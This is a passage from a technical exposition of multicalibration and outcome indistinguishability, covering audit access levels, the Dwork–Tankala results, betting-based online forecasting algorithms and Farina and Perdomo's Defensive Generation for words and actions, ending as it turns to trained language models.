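These limits describe the worst possible sequence. Huang and colleagues built a single algorithm that does better on easy sequences and needs no advance information about whether the sequence is easy. It starts with one band from 0 to 1 and splits a band in half once the forecaster has used it often enough. Over $N$ uses, a band of width $w$ adds a rounding error of about $Nw$ and a random error of about $\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithms. The two errors are equal at $N = 1/w^2$, so the algorithm splits the band then. If the chance of rain is always 30 percent, only bands near 30 percent become narrow, so random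 errors build up on only a few distinct forecasts. If the chances range over the whole scale, splitting stops at about $T^{1/3}$ bands, the same grid as in Hart's proof.

When the chance of rain is constant, the calibration error is about $\sqrt{T}$. When it takes $J$ different values in succession, the error is about $\sqrt{JT}$, which for four seasons over a million days is 2,000. With 100 values over the same period, the error is no better than $T^{2/3}$. If the chance drifts slightly every day, the bound is about $\sqrt{T} + (TC)^{1/3}$, where $C$ is the total of its daily distances from some constant. For a million days and an average distance of 1 percentage point, this is about 3,150. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) first proved this last bound, with a different algorithm that works only for ordinary calibration. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*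 (2026) extends the approach to outcomes with more than two values.

The algorithm by Huang and colleagues also works for chances that change every day, if the context predicts the changes and the groups can express the rule. For example, a chance of rain that jumps between 80 and 20 percent with the air pressure counts as easy if falling-pressure days and steady-pressure days are among the groups.

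## What does outcome indistinguishability require of a predictor?

Multicalibration requires forecasts to be right on average within many overlapping groups. Outcome indistinguishability concerns the broader question of whether anyone could tell the outcomes that occurred from outcomes drawn at random according to the forecasts. Dwork and colleagues first defined it for cases drawn independently from a fixed population, and later work extended it to sequences chosen by an adversary.

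### Real and simulated patients

In Dwork and colleagues' main example, a medical board audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years after a treatment. The board receives one of two batches of patient files, with an outcome attached to each file. One batch contains the outcomes that occurred. In the other, a computer has drawn each outcome at random with the probability the program gave, so about 70 of every 100 patients with a 70 percent forecast are recorded as surviving. The program passes if the board can't tell which batch it has.

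Let $x$ be a patient's file, $y$ the real outcome (1 if the patient survived), $p(x)$ the forecast, and $\tilde y$ the simulated outcome, which is 1 with probability $p(x)$. A test $A$ gives each pair of file and outcome a score of 0 or 1. For a class $\mathcal{A}$ of tests and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the predictor is outcome indistinguishable if every test $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon .$$

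The left side is the test's advantage. Suppose a test scores 1 for smokers who survived. If they make up 6 percent of the real batch and 9 percent of the simulated one, the advantage is 0.03, so the program fails if the tolerance is 0.01.

With only two outcomes, every test comes down to an average of forecast errors. Let $a(x) = A(x,1)-A(x,0)$ be the difference that the outcome makes to the score, which is 1, 0 or $-1$. Then $A(x,y)=A(x,0)+a(x)\,y$. The first term is the same in both batches and cancels, so

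$$\text{advantage} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[a(x)\,(y-p(x))\big]\Big| .$$

For the smoker test, $a(x)$ is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, so the test's advantage is the average error of the forecasts for smokers multiplied by the share of smokers.

A board that studies many files together can notice smaller differences. Suppose it can tell 100 real outcomes from 100 simulated ones with an advantage of 0.1. If we replace the real outcomes with simulated ones, one file at a time, the probability of a given verdict changes by 0.1 in total, so at least one replacement changes it by 0.001 or more. Filling in the other 99 files turns the board's procedure into a test on that single file with an advantage of at least 0.001. So if a predictor keeps the advantage of every such single-file test below 0.001, the board's advantage on batches of 100 stays below 0.1.

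### Two halves that nobody can tell apart

Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient procedure can tell which half a patient belongs to any better than guessing. For instance, every file might contain an encrypted copy of the outcome, and nobody has the key. A predictor that assigns everyone a 50 percent chance of survival is off by 50 percentage points for every patient, yet it passes every efficient test.

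To see why, suppose a test had an advantage of 0.1 against this predictor, scoring higher on real outcomes. Somebody could then guess that a patient survives when $a(x)=1$ and dies when $a(x)=-1$, and toss a coin when $a(x)=0$. The guess would be right with probability

$$\tfrac12+\mathbb{E}\big[a(x)\,(y-\tfrac12)\big] = 0.6 ,$$

which contradicts the assumption that nobody can do better than guessing.

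An observer with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and check whether each outcome matches the file. All the real outcomes would match, but only half of the simulated ones, which gives an advantage of 0.5. This equals the average absolute error of the forecasts. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) explains that no test's advantage exceeds that average error, and that the best test reaches it if the class contains every possible test. The definition therefore requires forecasts to match the true probabilities when the class contains every test, but when it contains only efficient tests, the definition can allow the largest error a 50 percent forecast can have.

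A guarantee for a small, well-chosen class of tests can still be more useful than a low average error. Hu and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts who will repay a loan. It is right about 99 percent of the majority group, but it rejects everyone in a minority group that makes up a tenth of applicants, although 40 percent of that group would have repaid. Its overall error is 4.9 percent. But a test that scores 1 for members of the minority who repay has an advantage of 0.04, because they are 4 percent of real applicants and the classifier predicts none. A system that detects obstructions on the road with 1 percent error might likewise make all its errors on pedestrians and parked cars. Hu and colleagues would sometimes prefer a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and an advantage of 0.01 on the tests that matter to one with 0.1 for both.

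A stricter version gives the board the true probabilities and requires that it can't tell them from the forecasts. Dwork and colleagues show that one simple test then forces the predictor to be nearly exact whenever the true probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The test scores 1 with probability $1-|y-p|$. In the example of the two halves, the true probabilities would always score 1 and the 50 percent forecast would score 1 half the time. No real board could run this test, since nobody can observe the true probabilities.

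Whether a predictor passes every efficient test also depends on what the files contain. If a laboratory developed a blood test that revealed which half a patient was in, adding the results to the files would let an efficient test reject the 50 percent forecast.

### What the board may examine

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to the program, each of which allows every test that the level before it allows.

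| The board may use | Equivalent property | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Files and outcomes | Multi-accuracy | Order $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The forecast for each file as well | Multicalibration | Order $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Up to $q$ queries about any patients, real or invented | | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| The program's code | | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

Size here means the number of elementary logic gates in a circuit that computes the predictor. Each test has size $s$, except in the last row, where its size may grow polynomially with the length of the code. Each file has $d$ bits.

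Multi-accuracy requires the average forecast to match the average outcome in every group of a given collection. The test for a group scores 1 if the patient belongs to it and survived. As in the smoker example, its advantage is the group's average error times its share of the population. Every test also defines two groups, the patients for whom it scores 1 if they survive and those for whom it scores 1 if they die. The test's advantage is at most the sum of the average errors in the two groups. So a class of tests translates into a collection of groups of about the same complexity, and vice versa. But small groups are harder to protect because errors in them produce little advantage. If the forecasts for 1 percent of patients are off by 10 points, the advantage is only 0.001.

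The second level matters because multi-accuracy allows arbitrary distinctions between people. Suppose every patient has a 50 percent chance of survival, and the program forecasts 100 percent for a random half of them and 0 for the rest. The average forecast is about right in every simple group of reasonable size, so a board without access to the forecasts would notice nothing. With access, it would find that about half of the patients given a 100 percent chance of survival had died.

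The argument for groups also works if each group is split by forecast, for example into smokers with a 70 percent forecast and smokers with an 80 percent forecast. A program whose forecasts are right on average in every such subgroup is multicalibrated. The advantage has to be much smaller than the calibration error allowed. To guarantee that a program with ten possible forecasts is within 10 percentage points in every group that makes up at least 1 percent of the population, except on forecasts it rarely uses in that group, the theorem requires an advantage of at most 0.00001.

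At the third level, the board can also ask what the program would predict for other patients, such as relatives of the patient in the file. This helps only if the questions depend on the file. Suppose the board instead queries the program beforehand and keeps a summary of fixed length. For each possible summary, there is a second-level test with that summary built in, so a program that passes all of those tests also passes the board's. At the fourth level, the board has the program's code, so it can run the program to do everything the other levels allow and can also look for patterns in the code.

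### Correcting the predictor until no test succeeds

To build a predictor that passes, start with a forecast of 50 percent for everyone and look for a test in the class whose advantage exceeds $\varepsilon$. If there is one, let $\Delta$ be its advantage with its sign (positive if real outcomes score higher), and replace every forecast $p(x)$ with

$$p(x)+\frac{\Delta}{2}\,a(x),$$

cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. Repeat this until no test succeeds.

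On the ten-day weather record, the test for rain on falling-pressure days scores 0.40 on the real outcomes and 0.25 on outcomes drawn from a constant 50 percent forecast, so its advantage $\Delta$ is 0.15. The first correction raises the forecast for those days to 57.5 percent, which reduces the advantage to 0.11. The second raises the forecast to 63.1 percent. At a tolerance of 0.05, the test stops succeeding after four corrections, when the forecast is 70.5 percent, although it rained on 80 percent of those days.

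This process has to end, because each correction brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities $p^*(x)$, even though nobody knows what they are. The argument tracks the average squared distance $\phi=\mathbb{E}[(p^*(x)-p(x))^2]$. Since $p^*(x)$ is the average outcome for file $x$, the advantage formula gives $\mathbb{E}[a(x)(p^*(x)-p(x))]=\Delta$. Expanding the square, a correction lowers $\phi$ by at least

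$$\Delta\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[a(x)\,(p^*(x)-p(x))\big]-\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a(x)^2\big]\;\ge\;\Delta^2-\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\;=\;\frac{3\Delta^2}{4}.$$

At the start $\phi$ is at most 1/4, because no probability is further than 1/2 from 50 percent. Each correction reduces $\phi$ by more than $3\varepsilon^2/4$, so there are at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ corrections. The limit is 33 for a tolerance of 0.1 and 3,333 for 0.01. If doctors later add new measurements to the files, the corrections can continue from the current predictor, and the same limit applies to the total. In the example of the two halves, $\phi$ starts at 1/4 and stays there, since no efficient test succeeds.

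The size bounds follow from the number of gates each correction adds. At the first two levels, a correction adds at most $3s$ gates, made up of two copies of the successful test, which compute $a(x)$, and a few gates for arithmetic. For a tolerance of 0.1, the predictor is therefore at most about 100 times as large as a test, however complicated the true probabilities are.

If tests can query the predictor, each copy of a test must contain $q$ copies of the current predictor, so each correction multiplies the predictor's size by about $2q+1$. With ten queries per test and 33 corrections, the bound on its size is about $10^{44}$ times the size of a test. Tests that read the predictor's code can grow with the code, which makes the bound doubly exponential. The bound is much smaller if the tests can examine only a little of the code. If their size grows no faster than the square root of the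 code's length, a predictor of size on the order of $s/\varepsilon^4$ is enough.

At every level, finding a test that succeeds is difficult in practice. Trying every test takes time proportional to the number of tests, and for rich classes of tests the search is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient general method. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) instead trains a second classifier on held-out data to tell real outcomes from outcomes sampled from the classifier being evaluated. If the second classifier succeeds on new data, the evaluated classifier has failed a test, but if it doesn't, a better test may still exist.

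### Why passing with queries can be hard

An imitation that only has to pass simple tests can usually be simple, but Dwork and colleagues show that this stops being true once the tests can query the predictor. Their proof assumes that it is hard to count cliques, which are sets of people in a network who all know one another. The fastest known methods for counting cliques become much slower as the cliques get larger.

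In the construction, each "individual" is a network of $n$ people together with a clique size, and the outcome is the correct answer to a yes-or-no question about the number of cliques of that size. For each size, one test checks whether the outcome is right. Counting cliques of ten directly would take too long, but a clique of ten that includes Alice consists of Alice and a clique of nine among her friends. So the test uses the predictor to get the number of cliques of nine among each person's friends, adds up these numbers, and divides by ten, because the sum counts every clique of ten once for each member.

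This works only if the predictor is right about cliques of nine. The test for that size checks this by querying the predictor about cliques of eight, and so on down to sizes that a test can count by itself. A predictor that passes all the tests must therefore answer the hardest questions correctly, although each test does little computation. Since the predictor is allowed a few mistakes, the tests also use a method by Goldreich and Rothblum that recovers the right count for any network from answers that are right for most random networks.

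With 1,000 people and 30 clique sizes, each test takes on the order of a billion steps. The fastest known way to count cliques of 30 people takes roughly $10^{71}$ steps. Unless a much faster method exists, a predictor that passes all 30 tests at a tolerance of 1/3,000 needs about as much time as computing the true answers. A predictor of about $10^{16}$ gates would be enough to pass tests of the same size that make no queries.

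The result for clique counting holds even for fairly large tolerances. Dwork and colleagues have a second result that rests on a weaker assumption, that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no fast randomised algorithm. This result applies only to tolerances that shrink as the files grow. Both results also hold when the board has the predictor's code, since it can then make any query it likes.

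Dwork and colleagues conclude that courts and regulators who use risk scores should let auditors query the scoring program. Using the same amount of computation, auditors who can query the program can run much stronger tests than auditors who have only a record of its past predictions.

### Predictors that pass tests larger than themselves

The bound of order $s/\varepsilon^2$ gives a predictor somewhat larger than the tests it passes, and several known arguments gave reason to think this was unavoidable. But Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, showed that for every pattern of yes-or-no outcomes there is a predictor of some size $k$ that passes all tests of size up to a fixed power of $k$, such as $k^{100}$. This is consistent with the earlier arguments, which choose outcomes to defeat predictors of a given size, because here the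 predictor's size can depend on the outcomes.

The reason is the same limit on the number of corrections. If a small predictor of size $s$ fails some test of size up to $s^{100}$, that test can be used to correct it, which raises its size to about $s^{100}$. The corrected predictor is then checked against tests up to the hundredth power of its new size, and so on. At a tolerance of 0.1, at most 33 corrections are possible, so at some stage the predictor passes every test up to the hundredth power of its size.

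In the case of the two halves, the predictor that assigns 50 percent to everyone is an extreme example. In general, though, the predictor may have to be huge. Dwork and Tankala's earlier paper, *Supersimulators* (2025), guarantees only that the predictor's size is at most $n^{10^{300}}$ for files of $n$ bits. The result is therefore useful in complexity theory but doesn't supply a predictor that anyone could run.

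### Betting on the tests

All of this assumes that cases come independently from a fixed population. For arbitrary sequences, Sandroni proved in 2003 that for any test, some forecaster can pass it at least as reliably as the true probabilities would in their worst case. His proof does not say how to find the forecaster. Dwork and colleagues point out that his tests also differ in having a right answer, which accurate forecasts should get. A test for outcome indistinguishability need not have one. For example, it might compare survival in two groups of patients, and if real survival differs between them, simulated survival should differ in the same way.

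Collina and colleagues give an algorithm for passing any finite list of tests on any sequence. The advantage formula now becomes an average over $T$ rounds, and the aim is to keep

$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a(x_t,p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)\Big|$$

small for every test $a$. Each test may depend on the forecast as well as the context and may take any value between $-1$ and $1$. The list should also include the negative of each test, so that errors in either direction count.

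The algorithm simulates an opponent who bets on the forecaster's failure. This opponent, whom Collina and colleagues call a "hater", divides a stake of 1 among the $N$ tests and wins $a(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)$ for each unit placed on test $a$. He shifts his stake towards tests that have done well by giving test $i$ a weight $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta G_i}$, where $G_i$ is the total that test has won so far and $\eta$ is a small number. This standard low-regret method ensures that his winnings are never far below those of the best single test.

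The forecaster knows the weights and can therefore work out the bettor's net stake at every possible forecast,

$$S(p)=\sum_i w_i\,a_i(x_t,p).$$

The bettor wins $S(p)(y-p)$, as Skeptic did when he bought $S(p)$ tickets in the game of Vovk and colleagues. As in defensive forecasting, the forecaster says 0 if $S(0)\le 0$ and 1 if $S(1)\ge 0$, so the bettor can't win. Otherwise $S$ changes from positive to negative or zero between two neighbouring values on a fine grid. Because the tests may be discontinuous, the forecaster chooses between these two values at random, with probabilities that make the average of $S$ zero. The bettor's expected winnings are then at most half a grid step, whatever the outcome.

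A bettor who can't win and who always does nearly as well as the best test is evidence that no test does well. To make this exact, follow the sum $\sum_i e^{\eta G_i}$, which starts at $N$. Let $g_i$ be what test $i$ wins in one round, a number between $-1$ and $1$. In that round the sum grows by a factor of

$$\sum_i w_i\,e^{\eta g_i}\;\le\;\exp\Big(\eta\sum_i w_i g_i+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big),$$

by an inequality due to Hoeffding. The quantity $\sum_i w_i g_i$ is the bettor's winnings in that round. After $T$ rounds the sum is at least $e^{\eta G}$, where $G$ is the total for the most successful test. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

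$$G\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\text{(the bettor's total winnings)}+\frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

The forecaster keeps the bettor's expected winnings at or below zero, apart from the rounding. With $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$ the other two terms are equal, and the expected error per round is at most

$$\frac{G}{T}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}} .$$

With $N$ = one million tests and $T$ = one million rounds, the bound $\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$ is about 0.005. With a thousand tests it would be about 0.004, so a thousand times as many tests raises the bound by only about 40 percent. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses both the contexts and the outcomes, as long as it doesn't see the forecaster's random choice in advance.

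The quality of such forecasts depends on the list of tests. If no test on the list depends on the forecast, $S(p)$ is the same for every $p$, and the forecaster always says 0 or 100 percent, much like the one who repeated the previous day's weather. Tests that depend on the forecast, as at the second level of access, would detect this over a longer record.

The algorithm also helps when cases come from a fixed population. One runs it on a sample of patients as though they had arrived in sequence, then predicts for a new patient using the rule from a randomly chosen round. Collina and colleagues obtain a sample size of order $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$, about 140,000 patients for a million tests and a tolerance of 0.01. Correcting a predictor repeatedly, with a fresh sample for each correction, needs order $\ln N/\varepsilon^4$, about 1.4 billion. Hu and colleagues refine the $\ln N$ factor, which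 can greatly overstate the sample needed when many of the tests are similar.

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) reverses the roles for a fixed population. The predictor runs the no-regret method, adjusting its probabilities for each individual in response to whichever test it currently fails, and passes every test after a limited number of rounds.

The betting algorithm's error depends on the number of tests only through its logarithm, but its computing time grows in proportion to that number. A million tests over a million rounds means $10^{12}$ weight updates, not counting the computation needed to find a good forecast. Multicalibration needs many more tests, because it adds up the absolute errors at all $m$ possible forecasts. Checking the total requires one test for each pattern of signs, or $2^m$ per group, about $10^{30}$ for 100 forecasts. The bettor can't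 keep a separate weight for each of these, so large collections of tests need methods that avoid listing every test.

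## Can the tests be passed online for words and actions?

The online guarantees so far concern events that either happen or don't. But a person writing an email picks each word from tens of thousands, and a driver picks a steering angle. An imitator that acts by sampling needs a distribution over all the possible words or angles, and the tests have to check that distribution.

### What changes with more than two outcomes

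A forecast for a yes-or-no outcome is a single probability, but a forecast for the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000 is a list of 50,000 probabilities that add up to 1. Using a separate yes-or-no forecaster for each word would not work, because two of them might each assign 100 percent to a different word.

For a quantity such as an exam score, no finite list of numbers describes every possible distribution. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) first extended outcome indistinguishability past yes-or-no outcomes, for cases drawn from a fixed population. Some of its predictors give a complete distribution, while others give only a few statistics, such as the mean and variance. If a designer fills in the rest by assuming a bell curve and the real outcomes are far from bell-shaped, an efficient test can always distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. One solution is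 to allow only tests whose average score depends on the outcomes only through the predicted statistics. Farina and Perdomo adopt this restriction for numbers and vectors. They don't need it for words, so their tests there may examine the entire forecast.

In their online version, the forecast $p_t$ is a distribution, which the forecaster may choose at random after seeing the context $x_t$. If $y_t$ is the real outcome, the online gap of a test $f$ is

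$$\text{gap}(f)=\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,f(x_t,p_t,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,f(x_t,p_t,\tilde y_t)\Big| ,$$

where $\tilde y_t$ is an outcome sampled from $p_t$. If the real outcomes had come from the forecasts, chance alone would produce a gap of about $\sqrt T$. Farina and Perdomo's algorithm, Defensive Generation, keeps the gap to this order on every sequence.

When the outcome is a word, a test amounts to a list of scores, one for each possible word. Suppose a person can answer yes, no or maybe, the forecast is 50, 30 and 20 percent, and a test scores these answers 0, 1 and 0.5. If the person says no, the real score is 1. An answer sampled from the forecast would score 0.4 on average, so this round adds 0.6 to the gap. In general, a round adds

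$$\sum_{j} f(x_t,p_t,j)\,\big(\mathbf 1[y_t=j]-p_{t,j}\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1[y_t=j]$ is 1 if the outcome was word $j$ and 0 otherwise. Passing the tests is therefore a form of multicalibration in many dimensions. Each word has its own forecast error, and each test weights all of them at once.

### Leaving Skeptic without a profitable bet

In the betting game of Vovk and colleagues, Skeptic buys tickets on rain. When the forecast covers many possible words, he can buy tickets on each word $j$, paying $p_j$ for a ticket that pays 1 if that word comes next. As before, past errors determine how many tickets $S_j(p)$ he buys at each possible forecast $p$. If the forecaster can keep Skeptic's expected gain at or below zero whichever word comes next, every test's gap stays at order $\sqrt T$.

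With two outcomes, the forecaster could search for a zero between the two ends of the scale. That search doesn't work for a list of 50,000 probabilities, and sometimes no single forecast is safe. Suppose there are three words and Skeptic always buys one ticket on the word with the lowest probability. That ticket never costs more than 1/3, so if an adversary sees the forecast and makes that word come next, Skeptic gains at least 2/3. The forecaster can prevent this by choosing at random among three forecasts, each of which gives a different word 32 percent and the other two 34 percent, as long as the adversary doesn't see which one is chosen. Whichever word comes next, Skeptic has a one in three chance of gaining 0.68 and otherwise loses 0.32. His expected gain is 0.013, and it shrinks further as the three forecasts move closer together.

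The general task is to find a way of choosing a forecast at random that keeps Skeptic's expected gain below a small tolerance for every possible next word. Optimisation researchers call this an expected variational inequality. If $S$ is continuous, a single safe forecast exists, but finding one can be as hard as finding an equilibrium of a two-player game, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Allowing a random choice makes the problem easy, even if $S$ is discontinuous.

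Farina and Perdomo describe two ways to solve it. In the simpler one, the forecaster starts from a trial forecast, looks at which tickets Skeptic would buy, raises the prices of those words a little, and repeats. After enough repetitions, it announces one of the trial forecasts at random. In the example with three words, the trial forecasts would circle around equal prices. Round $t$ takes about $t^2$ repetitions, which adds up to some $3\times10^{17}$ over a million rounds.

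The faster algorithm uses the ellipsoid method to search for a distribution $z$ of the next word that would let Skeptic gain against every forecast. No such $z$ exists, because Skeptic gains nothing on average against the forecast $p=z$. The search proves this by trying a short list of forecasts that together rule out every $z$. Some weighting of these forecasts is therefore safe, and ordinary convex optimisation finds it. The length of the list grows only like $\log t$, so the total time for $T$ rounds grows almost in proportion to $T$ if the tests use a limited number of features. The time per round also grows as a power of the number of outcomes. Farina and Perdomo do not specify the power, but for a vocabulary of 50,000 even a cube would mean about $10^{14}$ steps per word.

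### Tests that read the text through an embedding

Farina and Perdomo's example for language uses an embedding $\Phi(x_t)$, a list of numbers that a fixed, trained language model computes to summarise the text so far. Each test has a table of weights $W$, with one row for each number in the embedding and one column for each word in the vocabulary. The score of a word is the sum of the embedding's numbers, each multiplied by its weight in that word's column. The size of the test, $\|h\|$, is the square root of the sum of all squared weights.

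In each round, the forecast error is 1 minus the forecast probability for the word that came, and minus the probability for every other word. Multiplying each number in the embedding by each error gives another table of the same shape as $W$. Let $M_T$ be the sum of these tables over all $T$ rounds. Its size measures how well any test can do, because a test's gap is at most $\|h\|\cdot\|M_T\|$. As in one-dimensional defensive forecasting, a forecaster who keeps Skeptic from gaining also limits how fast $\|M_T\|^2$ can grow. Each round adds at most the squared length of the embedding times the sum of the squared errors, which is at most 2. If $G$ is the largest squared length of an embedding, $\|M_T\|^2$ is therefore at most $2GT$, and the average gap per word is at most $\|h\|\sqrt{2G/T}$. Farina and Perdomo state the bound with a larger constant, which leaves room for approximate solutions:

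$$\frac{\text{gap}}{T}\;\le\;4\,\|h\|\sqrt{\frac{G}{T}} .$$

With $\|h\|=G=1$ and a million words, the bound is 0.004. It holds for infinitely many tests at once, and it doesn't depend on vocabulary size or on any assumption about where the text came from.

However, a gap of 0.004 per word is large compared with the frequency of most words. A word with a frequency of one in a thousand appears 1,000 times in a million words, but the bound allows the predicted count to be off by 4,000, so a forecaster who never predicts the word would pass. The bound falls to a tenth of the word's frequency only after 1.6 billion words.

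An algorithm by Noarov and colleagues does better on rare words if the list of tests is finite, because its error on each test depends on how much that test's score varied. With 100 million tests, the error in the count would be about 200, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. But the algorithm needs a separate weight for each test.

### A forecaster who repeats the last word

The tests in the language example ignore the forecast, so the number of tickets Skeptic buys doesn't depend on the prices. The forecaster can then keep him from gaining by giving 100 percent to the word on which he buys the most tickets. If he wants three tickets on "tea" and one on "coffee", then at a price of 1 for "tea" he breaks even if "tea" comes next and loses 2 if "coffee" does. At any lower price for "tea", he would gain if "tea" came next. So a forecaster that solves the step exactly must give 100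 percent to one word, unless several words are tied for the most tickets.

If the embedding is the same for every text, the tests only compare word counts, and the forecaster always predicts that the previous word will repeat. After "the", it gives "the" probability 1. Over a million words, its predicted count for each word is within 1 of the true count, although almost all its predictions are wrong. If the embedding separates texts about food from texts about work and nothing else, the forecaster predicts whatever word the person last used in a text of that kind. Perdomo and Recht's forecaster, which repeats the previous day's weather, is the simplest case.

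A test that examines the forecast can catch such a forecaster. Let each round's score be the probability the forecast gave to the word that appeared. The repeating forecaster always scores 1 on simulated outcomes and almost always scores 0 on the real text. Defensive Generation can include this test in its class, but the test involves every word in the vocabulary, so its size is $\sqrt d$ for $d$ words. If the forecaster solves each step exactly, the average gap is at most $2\sqrt{d/T}$. For 50,000 words, that is 0.45 after a million rounds and 0.045 after a hundred million.

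The strictest option is to keep a separate record for every value of the forecast and add up the errors, as the usual calibration error does. The worst-case error becomes very large as the number of outcomes grows. With ten outcomes, it grows like $T^{10/11}$ over $T$ rounds, which is about 0.28 per round after a million rounds. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* gives an algorithm that does better when the true distributions are simple, without needing to know in advance that they are. If the next word always comes from the same distribution over 50,000 words, the error is about 0.22 per word after a million words and 0.007 after a billion. For a person who mixes two fixed distributions in changing proportions, it is 0.37 after a million words and 0.04 after a billion. No method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

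Between these extremes, the designer can choose which properties of the forecast to test. A later paper, *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), shows that any class of tests can be passed online if some low-regret method can learn to bet with it. In each round the method picks one test, and the forecaster finds a random forecast on which that test's expected winnings are zero. The argument is the same as for the bettor with a finite list. The total error is at most the method's regret plus the sum of the tolerances. Low-degree polynomials in the embedding and the forecast are one such class.

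These tests all depend on the text only through the features the designer chose. If an embedding gives the same numbers for a sincere question and a sarcastic one, no test based on it can detect that the forecaster treats them alike.

### Steering round an obstacle

The choice of tests can matter even more for actions, which are often numbers. Consider a driver who always avoids an obstacle by steering 0.5 to the left or 0.5 to the right, equally often, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The average is 0. If the tests examine only averages, Farina and Perdomo's method puts all its probability on the average it predicts. If that average is correct, an imitator that follows the forecast will drive straight into the obstacle.

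A natural improvement is to also test the average square, which is 0.25 for this driver. Farina and Perdomo give a simple recipe for turning these two statistics into a distribution. For an average of 0 and an average square of 0.25, it puts probability 1/8 on $-1$, 1/8 on 1 and 3/4 on 0. This imitator would match the driver's average and variance but hit the obstacle three times out of four.

Testing the third and fourth powers too would solve the problem. The driver's average fourth power is 0.0625, while the recipe's is 0.25. Only the driver's own distribution matches the driver's averages for all of the first four powers. For a single number, Defensive Generation can efficiently handle any fixed number of powers.

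Passing the tests online is harder for actions with many components, such as the joint movements of a robot. Handling higher powers of the outcome efficiently requires an efficient way to minimise polynomials over the set of possible outcomes, which is not available in general. Farina and Perdomo give a full solution for averages, squares and products of pairs when the outcomes lie in a ball. In their example, the forecaster predicts rainfall in all 50 US states, and the tests check the average for each state and whether pairs of states, such as Massachusetts and Rhode Island, tend to be wet together. This takes 1,325 statistics, and the forecaster's distribution for each day consists of at most 101 possible rainfall maps. Real rainfall varies far more than that, but no test in the class would detect the difference.

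### From predicting the next word to writing a text

In the language example, the context in each round is the person's real text so far. The forecaster predicts one word, then learns which word the person wrote. An imitator that writes by itself adds its own words to the context, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The forecaster that always predicts the person's previous word passes all tests of word counts on the person's text, but it would write the same word over and over if it wrote its own text.

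Much better forecasters have a milder version of this problem. Suppose an imitator predicts the person perfectly, except that in each round it has a 0.1 percent chance of misspelling a word, and after a misspelling it writes nonsense. On the person's own text, this changes the average of any test with scores between 0 and 1 by at most 0.001, well within the tolerance of 0.004. But when the imitator writes alone, half of its texts turn into nonsense within about 700 words. Because the person never makes that mistake, the real text never shows what the imitator would do after it.

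Full matching limits this damage, even when it is measured only on the person's texts. KL divergence adds up over the words of a text, and in the chain rule that Arnon and colleagues use, the divergence at each word is averaged over the person's own histories. The misspelling adds 0.001 nats at each word, or 1 nat over 1,000 words. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between whole texts is then at most 0.71, and the true distance is 0.63. The online gap can't be added up this way, because errors of opposite sign cancel in its average. The forecaster that repeats the last word has almost no gap on word counts, but its KL divergence is infinite.

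A designer could treat a block of several words as a single outcome, so that the tests would cover short passages. Two-word blocks give 2.5 billion outcomes, and the computing time grows as a power of that number. Cao and Vempala's bound on windows of $k$ words applies to models trained offline.

The theorem lets an adversary choose the contexts, so the history need not be the person's own. The imitator could write it, as long as someone then reveals what the person would have said next. This is the harder requirement to meet, and Farina and Perdomo's later paper relaxes it in two ways.

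Outcomes can arrive late. For example, a doctor who predicts a disease may learn the answer only at a follow-up visit, after seeing many other patients. The forecaster can still forecast in every round, because it needs only the current test from the low-regret method, and such methods exist for delayed feedback. For tests that are linear in fixed features, the error grows like $\sqrt{T + D}$, where $D$ is the sum of all delays. If every outcome arrives 100 rounds after the forecast, the bound is about seven times as large as with immediate feedback.

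The second covers outcomes that the forecaster sometimes never learns. For example, a bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and it lends only if the forecast is good enough. In a small random share $\gamma$ of rounds, the forecaster announces a forecast that makes the outcome visible, such as one that leads to a loan. It multiplies the errors seen in those rounds by $1/\gamma$ to make up for the missing ones. A larger $\gamma$ means more deliberately bad forecasts, but a smaller one makes the estimates noisier. The best $\gamma$ gives a total error of order $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. For a million tests and a million rounds, $\gamma$ is about 7 percent and the average error is at most about 0.15, compared with 0.005 when every outcome is visible.

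An imitator can do better than the bank because it can ask the person what they would have said without changing its forecast, so the only error left is from noise. If it asks in a random tenth of the rounds, the bound is ten times as large as with full feedback, or 0.05 in the same example. The person must not be influenced by the forecast when answering, because this version assumes the outcome is settled before the forecaster chooses. The tests then compare the imitator's next word with the person's in the histories the imitator reached, but they don't check whether the person would ever have reached those histories.

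## Does a neural network trained in the ordinary way pass such tests?

The online algorithms choose their forecasts to pass every test in the class. Developers of language models instead train a network to minimise log loss on the next token. A network with the lowest possible loss for its size still usually passes large classes of tests, even if nobody wrote those tests down. The proofs of this rely on conditions that real training does not meet, so researchers have also compared the output of real models with what people write and say.

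### Tests on the next few tokens

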